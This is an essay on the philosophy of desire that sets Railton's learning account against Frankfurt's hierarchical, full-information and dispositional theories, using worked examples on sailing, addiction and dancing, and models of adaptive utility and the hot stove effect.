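The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between how rewarding an outcome was and how rewarding the person expected it to be. The rate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the error the person corrects after each outcome. Suppose Ruth expects a day of sailing to be worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, each trip turns out to be worth 0.3, and the rate is 0.2.

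| Trip | Estimate before | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.600 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.780 | −0.480 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.684 | −0.384 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.607 | −0.307 | 0.546 |

Each trip removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after *n* trips her estimate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ. After ten trips it is about 0.36, and it keeps approaching 0.3 without reaching it.

This fits Railton's account in several ways. Ruth can correct her estimate without a theory about boats, because each afternoon that is worse than she expected lowers it. The first trip changes her estimate most because it surprises her most, and once her estimate is right, more trips of the same kind make no difference. A trip that is better than she expected raises the estimate. If the fifth trip were worth 0.9, her estimate would rise from 0.546 to 0.617. With a rate of 1, it would jump to 0.9, because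 she would judge sailing entirely by her most recent trip.

The brain appears to do something similar. In the standard neuroscientific picture, which Lauria and Deonna (2017) describe in their *Introduction* to the book, someone who wants a banana anticipates a reward and then compares it with the one she gets. Alonzo Fyfe, a blogger who rejects much of Railton's account, accepts this part of it. Fyfe (2018) explains in *On Desire 2018. Part 53* that an outcome exactly as good as expected produces no reward signal, but a better one does.

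However, the rule uses one number for Ruth's favour, her expectation and her motivation, which are separate parts of a desire on Railton's account. It also treats all trips alike. If Ruth would love a calm lake but classes every trip simply as sailing, her wet days at sea will lower her estimate for the lake too. Railton acknowledges that learners depend on the categories they can recognise. He also says that expectations only tend to become accurate, since any limited run of experience may be untypical.

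The rule applies most naturally to things a person can try repeatedly. A reward that comes only after a long series of steps needs a more elaborate rule, and some things, such as the world two hundred years from now, can't be tried at all. Railton thinks people can still learn about more abstract desires if they can detect, even indirectly, a gap between what they imagined and what happens when they bring it about. For example, a campaigner might find that the law she fought for does not help the people she had in mind. But Railton claims to have shown only that learning is possible in core cases, where experience of what a thing is like bears directly on whether to want it.

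### Wanting without liking

Railton thinks that desires guide actions and also adjust to the results. He thinks a creature whose desires guided its actions but never adjusted to the results would be a danger to itself and to others. Addiction may be an example of what happens when this adjustment fails.

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson distinguish liking from wanting. Liking is a positive feeling towards something, such as eating. Wanting, which they call incentive salience, is what draws attention and effort towards it. Normally liking produces wanting, as in the dogs with full stomachs. But addicts can still crave a drug intensely when it no longer gives them euphoria. The opposite happens in weakness of will, when someone who finds the thought of an early swim delightful stays in bed.

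Someone who stopped liking the taste of coffee would usually want it less and less. According to the summary of the 2012 address, Railton holds that addictive drugs act directly on wanting and bypass the correction that liking normally provides. An addict may get an experience worth 0.1 from the drug every day for years while his motivation to take it stays at 0.9. In the abstract of *Desire and Addiction* (2017), a talk at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Railton describes addiction as "a regulative failure internal to desire", meaning that one part of the desire no longer regulates another. He calls it inaccurate to describe addiction as a desire too strong for reason to resist, as people often do.

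Disappointment can fail to weaken an addict's craving whether or not he endorses it. Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his craving, but disappointment may affect it as little as it affects the unwilling addict's. It is less clear what Railton should say about an addict who still enjoys the drug. His enjoyment wouldn't reduce his desire, so the fault would have to be that he wants the drug far more than he likes it.

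Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) argues instead that addiction distorts the reward a person's brain predicts and leaves his desires unchanged. The rule can illustrate how this might work. Suppose a drug is worth 0.3 to someone who already expects that, but it also acts on his brain in a way that adds 0.5 to every prediction error. His estimate will rise to 0.4, then to 0.48 and 0.544, and on towards 0.8. Taking the drug again can't correct the estimate, because each dose adds the same 0.5 to the error. The prediction need not be conscious, so he may sincerely say that the drug does nothing for him any more.

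Observing addicts would be a hard way to decide between these views, since both imply that addicts will crave a drug they do not enjoy. They differ over what counts as part of a desire. Railton includes the expectation and the motivation, so on his view the desire itself is defective when these stop responding to experience. Arpaly and Schroeder leave out the expectation, so they can say that an addict who neglects his children may care about them as much as he ever did. Railton could probably agree, since the addict may still favour his children's welfare far more than the drug. In *Liking versus Wanting*, a paper he decided not to revise, the philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests that the wantings studied in this research are really goals or intentions. If so, the craving might not be a desire in Railton's sense.

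### Does disappointment correct only the means?

The lawyer's case still allows the reply that she wanted a partnership only as a means to something else. Chappell (2009), in *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, raised this problem for an earlier paper of Railton's with much the same view. His example is someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because she expects a new and pleasant taste. To Chappell this sounds purely instrumental. She wants the taste, the fruit is a way to get it, and a bland fruit shows only that she picked the wrong way. He then distinguishes five ways in which the expectation could relate to what she wants:

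- In an instrumental desire, she really wants the taste, and anything else that tasted the same would do as well.
- In a pure ultimate desire, she wants to eat the fruit and has no further expectation of it.
- In a conjunctive desire, she wants to eat this fruit and wants it to taste good, so a bland fruit thwarts her desire.
- In a conditional desire, she wants to eat it provided that it tastes good, so a bland fruit cancels her desire without thwarting it.
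- In a contingent desire, she wants to eat the fruit for its own sake, and she gets what she wants even if it is bland. But the desire depends causally on the expectation, and she will lose it if the fruit disappoints her.

Experience can't correct a pure ultimate desire, because the desire involves no expectation to disappoint. Chappell thought Railton might reply that people don't have such desires. Conjunctive and conditional desires can end in disappointment, but a bland fruit doesn't show that it was a mistake to want a tasty one. A contingent desire is the only kind in which someone wants a thing for its own sake and then stops wanting it because of what it was like. Chappell's best guess was that Railton thinks people's ultimate desires regulate one another in this way. Railton's chapter partly supports that reading, since he counts the lawyer's desire as intrinsic.

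The trouble with a contingent desire is that it may depend on the expectation blindly. Chappell imagines that he gets a painful headache from the cold every time he eats ice cream. Eventually he dislikes ice cream for its own sake, and he still dislikes it after learning how to avoid the headaches. That looks more like conditioning than learning, and it invites the complaint that Piper made against Brandt. Chappell mentions that a higher-order desire to keep only those desires that live up to their expectations could give the change a rationale. But small children find out what they like without seeming to have any such desire.

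Railton has a better reply. In each of the four structures that involve an expectation, the person expects something besides the object, and either wants that further thing or is merely caused to change by it. Belief suggests that an expectation can instead be about the object itself. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe expects it to be safe, and this expectation isn't a further belief that she holds in order to be right about the bridge. Similarly, the lawyer expected to find the partnership itself satisfying. Satisfaction wasn't a separate product of the partnership, as her salary was. Tooming uses the same idea as his standard for whether a desire is correct.

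One can test this by asking whether, as an associate, she would have accepted an equally satisfying life as a vet if someone had offered it and she had believed the offer. If she would have taken it without regret, her desire for a partnership was instrumental and Chappell is right about her. Many ambitious lawyers would surely have turned it down, because they want the partnership itself as well as the satisfaction they expect from it.

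This reply does not help with the ice cream case. His headaches came from eating ice cream in a particular way, but he learned to dislike it no matter how he ate it. If he ate it without pain often enough, the same process might correct his dislike, but he is unlikely to try.

### Is the change a discovery?

Fyfe (2018), in *On Desire 2018. Part 55*, objects that even if experience changes a person's desire for something, the person has not learned the thing's true value, because it has none. Fyfe compares the lawyer to a man who drinks from a cup he thinks contains hot chocolate and finds coffee. The man has not corrected his desire for what was in the cup, because he wanted hot chocolate and still does. Fyfe adds that people change in many ways without discovering anything. For example, somebody who has gained weight has not discovered his true weight, and somebody who fears bees after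 being stung has not discovered the true value of bees.

The comparison with weight leaves out the expectation. A man's weight is not a forecast, so later events cannot show that it was wrong. The lawyer did have a forecast, and as her favour weakened, it came closer to how satisfied she actually was. This counts as learning if there is a fact about how well the life suits her, even if a partnership has no value independent of her. Railton's 1986 account of a person's good already relied on facts of that kind.

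Railton counts a change in desire as learning only if it responds to relevant evidence and the new valuation corresponds to a genuine value. Advertisers can produce desires that meet neither condition. They photograph a watch on someone handsome and at ease, and people want the watch whether or not they need one. If a single bee sting keeps a man out of his garden for the rest of his life, Railton can call that a mistake too.

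In Fyfe's other example, a hungry person's desire to eat fades as she fills up, but this doesn't show that eating never had any value. Railton can agree. The first plate of food was worth a lot to her and a third would be worth very little, so her desire could have been right throughout. It changed because the value of eating changed, not because she had been wrong, as the lawyer had been.

Fyfe also discusses Hume's remark that people soon stop valuing what they are used to. Fyfe thinks Railton offers this as a case of a desire coming to match the true value of its object, but Railton cites it as a case of error, in which people overlook what is good in a thing because it is always there. Railton's actual view gives Fyfe a stronger objection than the one he made. Suppose a man who once loved having breakfast with his wife now hardly notices it. His desire has faded through repeated experience,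 just as the lawyer's did. If breakfast was worth 0.9 to him in the first year and is worth 0.3 now, the rule will lower his estimate to 0.3 too. Railton calls the lawyer's change learning and the husband's an error, but we can't tell them apart by the fading alone.

To tell them apart, Railton needs a standard other than the person's latest experience. He could ask what the husband would want himself to want if he vividly grasped what life without his wife would be like. That seems to give the right result, but the learning account would then depend on the full-information account, so it would need an answer to doubts like Sobel's and Rosati's.

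Fyfe judges a desire by how useful it is to the person's other desires. He denies that a desire by itself can be mistaken. Railton uses trust as an example of a feeling that can be too strong or too weak. Fyfe agrees, but says that a woman is too trusting only if her trust exposes her to harms that would keep her from other things she wants, and not trusting enough if her suspicion makes her miss things she could have had. By the same standard, he can say that the lawyer is better off without her old ambition.

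This works well for trust, but suppose the lawyer's ambition lets her pay for her mother's care and impress everyone she wants to impress, while she finds every day at the office dreary. Her ambition is then very useful, but something still seems wrong with it. Fyfe could answer that she must also want to enjoy her days. If he counts that desire too, his judgement of her case comes close to Railton's. They would still disagree about whether her enjoyment matters only because she wants it.

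### Schroeder on what desires do

The two sides of the rule also help to explain how Railton differs from Schroeder, who developed his theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. Schroeder thinks that desires normally cause motivation and pleasure, but that they are desires because of their role in reward-based learning.

Ruth wants her daughter to be happy. She takes the girl swimming, and her daughter comes home much happier than Ruth expected. On Schroeder's theory, Ruth's desire makes this outcome count as a reward, and because it was better than she expected, her brain strengthens whatever led up to it. She becomes quicker to suggest swimming, and may start to like the smell of chlorine. This learning doesn't correct her desire for her daughter's happiness.

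Schroeder holds that desires determine the value of the experience in the rule, while Railton holds that a desire includes the estimate that experience corrects. They can therefore also disagree about addiction, because an inflated estimate is a defect in a desire only if the estimate is part of the desire.

Schroeder and Railton also draw different lessons from neuroscience. According to Lauria and Deonna, Schroeder argues in the same book that the brain structures involved in motivation are distinct from those involved in perception, memory and belief. He uses this against Scanlon's view that judgements about reasons motivate people, and it would count against Gregory's view too. Railton instead cites researchers who find it increasingly hard to separate cognition from emotion, and he thinks a single system in the brain tracks both confidence and reward. If Schroeder is right about the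 brain, belief and desire have less in common than Railton supposes. But two separate systems could still learn by the same kind of correction, so Railton's account of desire could still be right.

Railton's view fits Ruth's sailing better than it fits her desire for her daughter's happiness. People often take up a hobby because they expect to enjoy it and drop it when they don't. But it would be strange to say that Ruth expects her daughter's happiness to be satisfying and would want it less if it bored her. Railton could answer that experience shaped this desire too, since parents' love may deepen through many small exchanges that go better than they feared. That may explain how the desire grew, but it doesn't show that dull evenings with her daughter ought to weaken it.

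Something also has to determine how much each experience is worth. Schroeder thinks the person's intrinsic desires do. Railton can't give that answer for every desire, because he thinks experience corrects intrinsic desires too, so he has to rely on liking or satisfaction. But what people like also changes. Suppose that in her third season Ruth stops being seasick, and the kind of grey afternoon that used to be worth 0.3 to her is now worth 0.7. Her estimate will rise from about 0.3 towards 0.7, as it should. The calculation would be the same whether she had come to appreciate something that was there all along or had merely got used to the cold.

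## Where do endorsement and accuracy give different verdicts?

That calculation also leaves out whether Ruth is glad that she wants to sail. Frankfurt would begin with that question and would not need to know what her afternoons are worth to her. The two approaches often give the same verdict, because people tend to be glad of desires that turn out well. They give different verdicts when someone endorses an inaccurate desire or rejects an accurate one.

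Frankfurt's two addicts have the same irresistible craving, but the willing addict is delighted with it and the unwilling addict fights it. Nadia is nineteen and wholeheartedly set on becoming a detective, a job she knows only from films. Joan has gone to a weekly ballroom class for eleven years. She knows exactly what dancing is like, and it satisfies her as much as she expects. But her parents taught her that dancing is indecent, and she is so ashamed of wanting to dance that she wishes the desire would go away.

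The table shows what is wrong in each case according to each account, and what would fix it. It assumes that the drug harms both addicts and that neither enjoys it much any more.

| | Hierarchical account | Full-information account | Learning account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing addict | The craving is his own, but it would move him even if he rejected it. Remedy: a craving he could resist. | His informed self would probably want him not to want the drug. Remedy: treatment, once he sees why he needs it. | Disappointment does not weaken the craving. Remedy: make his wanting depend on his liking again. |
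| Unwilling addict | A desire he rejects moves him. Remedy: let his desire to refrain win, or end his objection to the craving. | The craving is bad for him, as he knows. Remedy: treatment, since more facts would not help. | The fault and the remedy are the same as for the willing addict. |
| Nadia | Nothing is wrong. | She might not want the job if she knew what it was like. Remedy: find out. | Experience has not tested her expectation. Remedy: try the work. |
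| Joan | A desire she rejects moves her. Remedy: stop dancing, or stop minding. | Her desire to dance is fine, but her wish to lose it is not. Remedy: get rid of the shame. | Her desire to dance has met its expectation for years and needs no remedy. |

### The two addicts

On the learning account, the same treatment would help both the willing and the unwilling addict, whatever they think of their craving. On Railton's full-information account, the craving is equally bad for both, but the unwilling addict already agrees with his informed self about it. The willing addict still has something to learn. If he has only a few weeks to live, though, his informed self might well agree with him.

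Only the hierarchical account makes a deep distinction between the unwilling addict and the willing one. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither man controls what he does, so a theory that bases responsibility on control has to treat them alike. A theory that bases it on whether an action expresses the person's self can excuse the unwilling addict and hold the willing one responsible, as Frankfurt did. Sripada's own version holds people responsible for what they do out of care for something. McConnell objects in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that this version gives the wrong result for real addicts, because it holds people who are struggling to recover responsible for their relapses. For instance, a man might start drinking again partly because he cares about his oldest friends and wants to keep them.

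The hierarchical account also allows two ways to end the unwilling addict's conflict. A clinic could weaken his craving until he was able to act on his desire to refrain. Or it could leave the craving as it is and give him a pill that made him delighted with it. The pill would turn him into the willing addict, who no longer has the conflict but still lacks free will.

Most people would think that the pill would make the man worse off. Frankfurt could point out that the man would refuse it if offered it now. But once he has taken it, he will be as contented as Huxley's conditioned citizens, and Frankfurt's account gives no one else grounds to object on his behalf. Railton can say that the man's informed self would still want him not to want the drug.

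### Nadia and Joan

Nadia has no conflict to resolve. She wants to be a detective, wants that desire to guide her, and would be sorry to lose it. On the full-information account, whether she is making a mistake depends on facts she doesn't have. Her desire is right, though by luck, if she would be just as keen after a month of typing up statements and waiting for phone records. If she wouldn't be, it is mistaken even before she applies. The learning account explains how she would find out, but it gives no reason to call her desire defective yet, because she hasn't had the experience it would need to respond to. Her wholeheartedness could make her slower to learn from that experience, just as Ruth's caring about sailing could slow Ruth's learning.

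Joan resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict in that she would rather not act on the desire that takes her to the hall on Thursdays, but they are otherwise very different. Her informed self would presumably want her to keep dancing and lose the shame. That advice would still have to take the shame into account, because Joan will drive home miserable from every class while it lasts. If nothing could ever cure it, her informed self might reluctantly recommend gardening instead.

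Watson would want to know whether Joan really thinks that dancing is bad. Watson describes a person whose upbringing has left him averse to divorce, although he sees no justification for staying married. The aversion comes with words like "wicked" and feelings of guilt, but Watson denies that it is one of the person's values. Michael Smith draws a similar distinction in his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). People can recognise a norm without embracing it. For example, someone may know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, and not care at all about replying that way.

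If Joan recognises her parents' rule but does not embrace it, Watson can say that her desire to dance, rather than her shame, expresses her values. That reverses Frankfurt's verdict without considering how satisfying dancing is. But if she sincerely judges that dancing is indecent, Watson has to say that the shame expresses her values, however poor her reasons. Both men then count her desire to dance as alien to her, and only an account that considers accuracy can count it as sound.

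### Ownership and authority

A defender of Frankfurt could say that these verdicts do not conflict, because he was asking whose desire it is, and accuracy does not settle that. Suppose a hypnotist gives Nadia a desire to teach chemistry, but no wish to act on it, and teaching chemistry would in fact satisfy her more than any other job. The desire would be accurate, but she could still reasonably say that it was not hers. Her desire to be a detective is hers even if it is a mistake, just as a false belief belongs to the person who holds it. If her aunt secretly threw away the application form to spare her a disappointment, Nadia would be right to be angry.

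It is harder to defend the same view of Joan. Scanlon mentions that a desire may be truly part of someone because of its role in her life, whether or not she controls it. By that measure, Joan's eleven years of Thursdays are a good reason to count the desire as part of her. The defender can reply that a habit of shouting at the children may have lasted as long, and that a person who rejects the habit should not have to call it part of who she is. This seems right about the shouting, but perhaps only because we think she is right to reject it.

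People usually assume that someone who endorses a desire has reason to plan around it. A critic can accept that Nadia's desire is her own and still ask whether it gives her such a reason. If a patient agrees to an operation because a surgeon who misread the scan told him it would save his leg, the decision is his, but his consent has little authority because it rests on a mistake. Similarly, Nadia endorsed her ambition because she expected to spend her days questioning suspects, but detectives spend most of theirs on paperwork. Frankfurt's view makes the objection harder to answer, because he wrote that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. If one uninformed preference gives Nadia no reason to join the police, it is hard to see how a second uninformed preference could give her one.

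The defender might answer that everyone chooses careers, spouses and children on poor information. If a false picture took away a person's authority over her desires, hardly anyone would have authority over the most important parts of her own life, and better-informed relatives would have too much. This is a good reason for other people to let Nadia make her own mistakes, but it gives her no reason to persist once she suspects that she is making one.

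The critic's objection therefore applies to Frankfurt's later claim that what people care about gives them reasons and determines what is important to them. It does not refute his account of ownership. Nadia cares about being a detective, but if she would stop caring after a month at a police station, she may have little reason to become one.

### Preferences among preferences

Economists and decision theorists can formally represent someone who is at odds with her own desires by letting her rank whole preference orderings. Philosophers had the idea first, and *Preference over preferences*, a paper that develops such a model, traces it to Frankfurt and to Richard Jeffrey's 1974 work. In that model, preferring to prefer x to y means valuing the act of willingly giving up y for x.

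The economist Amartya Sen wanted such rankings for a different reason. Economic theory uses a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen was particularly interested in commitment, in which people act on a principle even though it leaves them somewhat worse off. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that a single ranking cannot represent commitment and that economists need metarankings, which are rankings of rankings.

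Describing the unwilling addict takes only two preference orderings. In one he prefers the drug to abstaining, and in the other he prefers abstaining to the drug. He acts on the first but ranks the second above it. If he judged each ordering only by the choices it would lead to, and judged those choices by the preference he acts on, he would rank the ordering he already has first. He must be judging the orderings by something else, such as his values or his view of his own interests. This fits both Sen's point that one ordering cannot serve every purpose and Watson's view that values come first.

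Nadia could be a detective, a nurse or a joiner, and there are six ways to order these jobs by preference. While she trusts the films, she would like to value detective work as highly as possible and, other things being equal, to prefer nursing to joinery. After a month at a police station, she would like to value detective work as little as possible, and still to prefer nursing to joinery. The table shows how she would rank the six orderings at each time, with the most preferred job listed first in each ordering.

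| Rank | While she trusts the films | After a month at the station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | detective, nurse, joiner | nurse, joiner, detective |
| 2 | detective, joiner, nurse | joiner, nurse, detective |
| 3 | nurse, detective, joiner | nurse, detective, joiner |
| 4 | joiner, detective, nurse | joiner, detective, nurse |
| 5 | nurse, joiner, detective | detective, nurse, joiner |
| 6 | joiner, nurse, detective | detective, joiner, nurse |

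Both rankings are complete, because every ordering has its own rank, so Nadia has a preference between any two of them. Both are also transitive, because the ranks are numbers. If she ranks one ordering above a second, and the second above a third, she must rank the first above the third. While she trusts the films, she also ranks the ordering she actually has highest, so her preferences at the two levels agree. But the ranking rests on a false belief about what detectives do all day, and checking whether her preferences are consistent, at either level, would not reveal the error.

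Philosophers also disagree about how much second-order preferences should count in decisions. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that they do not trump first-order preferences and matter only when an action would change or maintain a first-order preference. This seems right in Joan's case. Whether she should go dancing this Thursday depends on how much she wants to dance, while her wish to be rid of that desire bears on whether she should see a therapist about it. Addiction is different because each dose helps keep the craving alive, so the unwilling addict's second-order preference bears on nearly every choice he makes about the drug.

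### Lewis's theory of value

One can avoid choosing between endorsement and accuracy by asking what a person would endorse if she were properly acquainted with it. David Lewis built a theory of value on this idea in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999). In outline, something is a value just when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then had to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

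Lewis took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. The unwilling addict desires the drug but does not value it, because he does not want to want it. This account can naturally stop at second-order desires, because a third-order desire is a wish to value something, and a person can wish that she valued opera without valuing it.

Conditions are ideal when a person imagines, as completely and accurately as possible, what it would be like if the thing were real. Nadia would have to imagine the phone records as well as the arrests. If she and the rest of us would still want to want the job, then the job is a value.

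Railton's account is the closest to Lewis's theory. Murphy observes that, of the full-information accounts he compares, only Railton's uses second-order desires. But Railton's adviser wants things on behalf of someone who knows less, whereas Lewis asks what people would want themselves to want. Lewis also requires imagination where Railton requires complete knowledge. Imagination suits things that people want for their own sake, but it suits Lonnie's glass of milk less well, because he could imagine the taste perfectly without discovering that he was dehydrated.

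Joan is a problem for Lewis. She dances every week, so she needs no help imagining it, and she still wishes she did not want to dance. If she would go on wishing this under the fullest acquaintance, her disposition counts against dancing as a value. Lewis could reply that she is not fully acquainted with dancing until she has imagined it without the shame. This reply is promising, but imagining a life without shame may not make her want one, because she might see it as a life in which she had lost her decency.

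Lewis could also reply that Joan is only one of "us", and that most people would want to want to dance, but this reply requires people's dispositions to agree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for theories of this kind, because it is unclear what they should say if people's responses would differ. If half of us would side with Joan's parents however well we imagined a waltz, either dancing is not a value or it is a value only for some people.

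The theory may also make value depend too much on us. Lewis denied that it implies different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort". If the pill that made the unwilling addict content were in the water supply, and no amount of imagining undid its effects, it would be odd to conclude that addiction had become good.

### Informed endorsement

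A more modest proposal keeps Frankfurt's hierarchy but requires the higher-order attitudes to be informed. *Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work, discusses a smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. The post notes that this may not be a real second-order preference, since he may only believe that it is good to think smoking is bad. It suggests asking whether smoking is in fact bad, and whether people with such preferences tend to do well in the world as it is.

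This proposal gives the expected results for the first three people. The unwilling addict is right to reject his craving, because the drug does what he thinks it does. The willing addict would probably stop delighting in his craving if he saw clearly how it harms him. Nadia's endorsement counts for little until she knows more about the job. Joan's wish to be rid of her desire would lose its force if it depended on a belief that dancing coarsens people, since she has known her fellow dancers for eleven years and they are mild-mannered.

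The proposal is much more attractive as an account of when endorsement gives a desire authority than as an account of ownership. Frankfurt could accept it as an account of authority without giving up anything he said about ownership. As an account of ownership, it would be implausible, because it would imply that Nadia's ambition is not hers until she has looked into it, and perhaps that young people have no desires of their own.

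Shame that rests on no belief is still a problem. Joan may agree that dancing harms nobody and go on feeling ashamed. One could then say, with Watson, that her attitude is only a feeling left over from her upbringing. But Brandt would have to call the feeling rational if it survived cognitive psychotherapy.

### Learned endorsement

Railton's learning account suggests another combination. If a desire carries an expectation that experience can correct, the same may be true of a desire about a desire. On this view, people learn which desires to endorse much as they learn which foods they like. Nadia expects to be glad that her ambition guides her, but she may find that it makes her a worse friend and disrupts her sleep. She would then endorse it less, even if she still enjoyed the work.

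*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes people who identify with a change that experience has made in their preferences from people who do not. Suppose Nadia joins the police and loses interest in the work by twenty-five. She may say that she has grown up, or that the job has worn her down. The loss of interest is the same in both cases, but in the second she would like her old enthusiasm back.

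She can judge the change only by relying on other attitudes, which experience has shaped too. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared the growth of knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who have to stand on some planks while they replace others. The comparison fits desires quite well. The attitudes she relies on may themselves be mistaken, just as the planks the sailors stand on may be rotten.

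Joan may be doing this. Suppose she expects being a person who wants to dance to be worth only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every Thursday she drives home ashamed, and being that person does feel worth about 0.2. Her prediction error is about zero, so under the rule for correcting estimates she has nothing to correct. Her low opinion of the desire comes true each week because she holds it, even though the dancing goes as well as ever.

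A different kind of evening could break the cycle. If her whole family danced at her niece's wedding and Joan went home happy, the experience might be worth 0.9, and at a learning rate of 0.2 her estimate would rise to 0.34. One more drive home from the Thursday class would lower it to about 0.31. She would need many evenings like the wedding, and she is likely to avoid them while she is ashamed.

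## Does continued exposure lead to one stable set of desires?

Joan's low opinion of her own desire could last for the rest of her life if she avoids the evenings that might change it. But avoidance may not be the only obstacle. One kind of learner does end up with settled and accurate desires by continuing to try things, but others may not.

### Learning a fixed liking

Economists usually assume that people know their own preferences. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot dropped this assumption in the 1970s in their theory of adaptive utility. In this theory, a person has a utility function, which measures how much each outcome is worth to her, but she is unsure what it is and learns about it from experience. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, points out that companies give away free samples and that buyers test-drive cars. Both practices would be much less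 useful if buyers already knew how much they would like the product.

Suppose Ruth has a fixed liking for sailing, defined as her long-run average enjoyment of a day on the water. Before her first trip, her best estimate of it is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and therefore a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. This means she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between 0.7 and 1.1. On this scale, 1 represents a very good day, and a perfect day would score higher. Her enjoyment of single trips varies around the true figure because of the weather and the company, also with a variance of 0.04.

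If both kinds of uncertainty follow the bell-shaped normal curve, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, gives her estimate after *n* trips:

estimate = (*v* × 0.9 + *n* × *u* × average of the trips) ÷ (*v* + *n* × *u*).

Here *u*, the variance of her first estimate, equals *v*, the variance of single trips, so her first estimate counts as much as one trip. If her trips average 0.3, her estimate is (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.6 after one trip and (0.9 + 1.2) ÷ 5 = 0.42 after four.

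| Trips | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Under the fixed-rate rule, every trip moved Ruth's estimate by the same fraction of the error, so one unusual trip could always unsettle it. Under this rule, the first trip corrects half the error and the hundredth only about a hundredth of it, so her estimate settles. The order of the trips makes no difference, because the formula uses only their average. After many trips, her starting point hardly matters either. If she had begun at 0.1, she would be at 0.26 after four trips, and after thirty-nine the estimates from the two starting points would differ by only 0.02.

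For this convergence to happen, Ruth must keep sailing, and her liking for it must stay the same while she learns about it. Her trips must be a fair sample of what sailing is like for her, or she must know how to correct for the ways they are unrepresentative. She must also start with some doubt, because if she were certain of 0.9, she would attribute every wet afternoon to bad luck.

A learner of this kind can't predict which way she will change her mind. Before her first trip, Ruth knows that she will probably revise her estimate, typically by about 0.14, but she expects a rise as much as a fall. Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that if a rational learner could foresee information that would lower her estimate, she would have lowered it already. A friend who remembers Ruth on the ferry can predict the direction only because he uses evidence that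 she has neglected. So when someone says that she doesn't think much of opera but is sure she would love it after a few visits, either her estimate is out of date or she expects the visits to change her taste.

It can also be rational for her to choose something she expects to like less. Houlding imagines someone who has eaten many apples but never a banana, and has to buy one of the two for lunch. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and a banana will turn out to be worth either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal chance. The banana's expected value is 0.55, so for a single lunch she should buy the apple. But if she will choose again tomorrow, she should buy the banana today, because after one taste she can choose whichever fruit she prefers. That gives her an expected 0.55 today and 0.75 tomorrow, a total of 1.3, compared with 1.2 from two apples. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot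 (1987) describe early exploration as an investment in information.

Shoppers may sometimes try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane of three years of American liquid detergent purchases. A model in which buyers did this fitted the data slightly better than one in which they bought whatever looked best that day. The buyers were probably learning more about the detergents than about their own tastes.

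### When people stop too soon

The condition most likely to fail is that Ruth keeps sailing. People tend to give up what has disappointed them, and so they stop learning about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterward avoided even cold ones.

Suppose a village choir sings well on half its evenings and badly on the rest. A good evening is worth 1.0 to a member and a bad one 0.2, while staying at home is always worth 0.5. The choir is the better choice in the long run, since its evenings average 0.6. Priya and Tom both join, and each will leave if their evenings so far average less than 0.5. Priya's first evening is bad, so she leaves and never finds out that she was unlucky. Tom has a good evening and then a bad one, which leaves his average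 at 0.6, so he stays. Another bad evening would lower it to 0.47, and he would leave too. Half of all new members who follow this rule leave after one evening, and roughly seven in ten leave eventually.

The opposite mistake, overestimating an option, corrects itself. Suppose the choir were worse, with good evenings worth 0.8 and bad ones worth nothing, so that the book was the better choice. Someone whose first evening was good would come back, but the more often she came, the closer her average would get to 0.4, and eventually she would leave. A false aversion doesn't get corrected this way, because it keeps people from the experience that would correct it. Ruth was fortunate to overestimate sailing, because that led her to find out what it was like. An accountant who wrongly expects to hate sailing never buys a boat, and so never discovers the mistake.

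Denrell later showed that the bias arises even when people try a thing less often rather than giving it up altogether. In his example, a learner samples something whose true average is zero. After two samples, the learner takes ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they don't. A starting average of +1 will shrink, on average, to about 0.17 because of the ten further samples, while a starting average of −1 will shrink only to about −0.67. If single experiences have a standard deviation of 1, about 59 per cent of these learners end up with an average below zero.

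Bayesian learning only partly prevents this, even though a Bayesian learner gives less weight to a small sample. Denrell considered Bayesian learners facing many different options, half of which had a true value above zero. Their estimates were right on average, as they must be, because a Bayesian learner cannot predict whether it will revise an estimate up or down. But between 53 and 58 per cent of the estimates ended below zero, depending on how much single experiences varied. The learners with low estimates had seen less, so their negative views were modest, while a smaller number of learners held more extreme positive views.

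Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* that systematic errors can arise even when people know exactly how their sample of experiences came about and process it perfectly. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) adds that someone following the best possible policy may still come to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain one that is equally good on average. Priya can see that one evening is poor evidence, but it may still be sensible for her to stay at home, because each further evening would require her to give something up and she has no special reason to expect it to be better.

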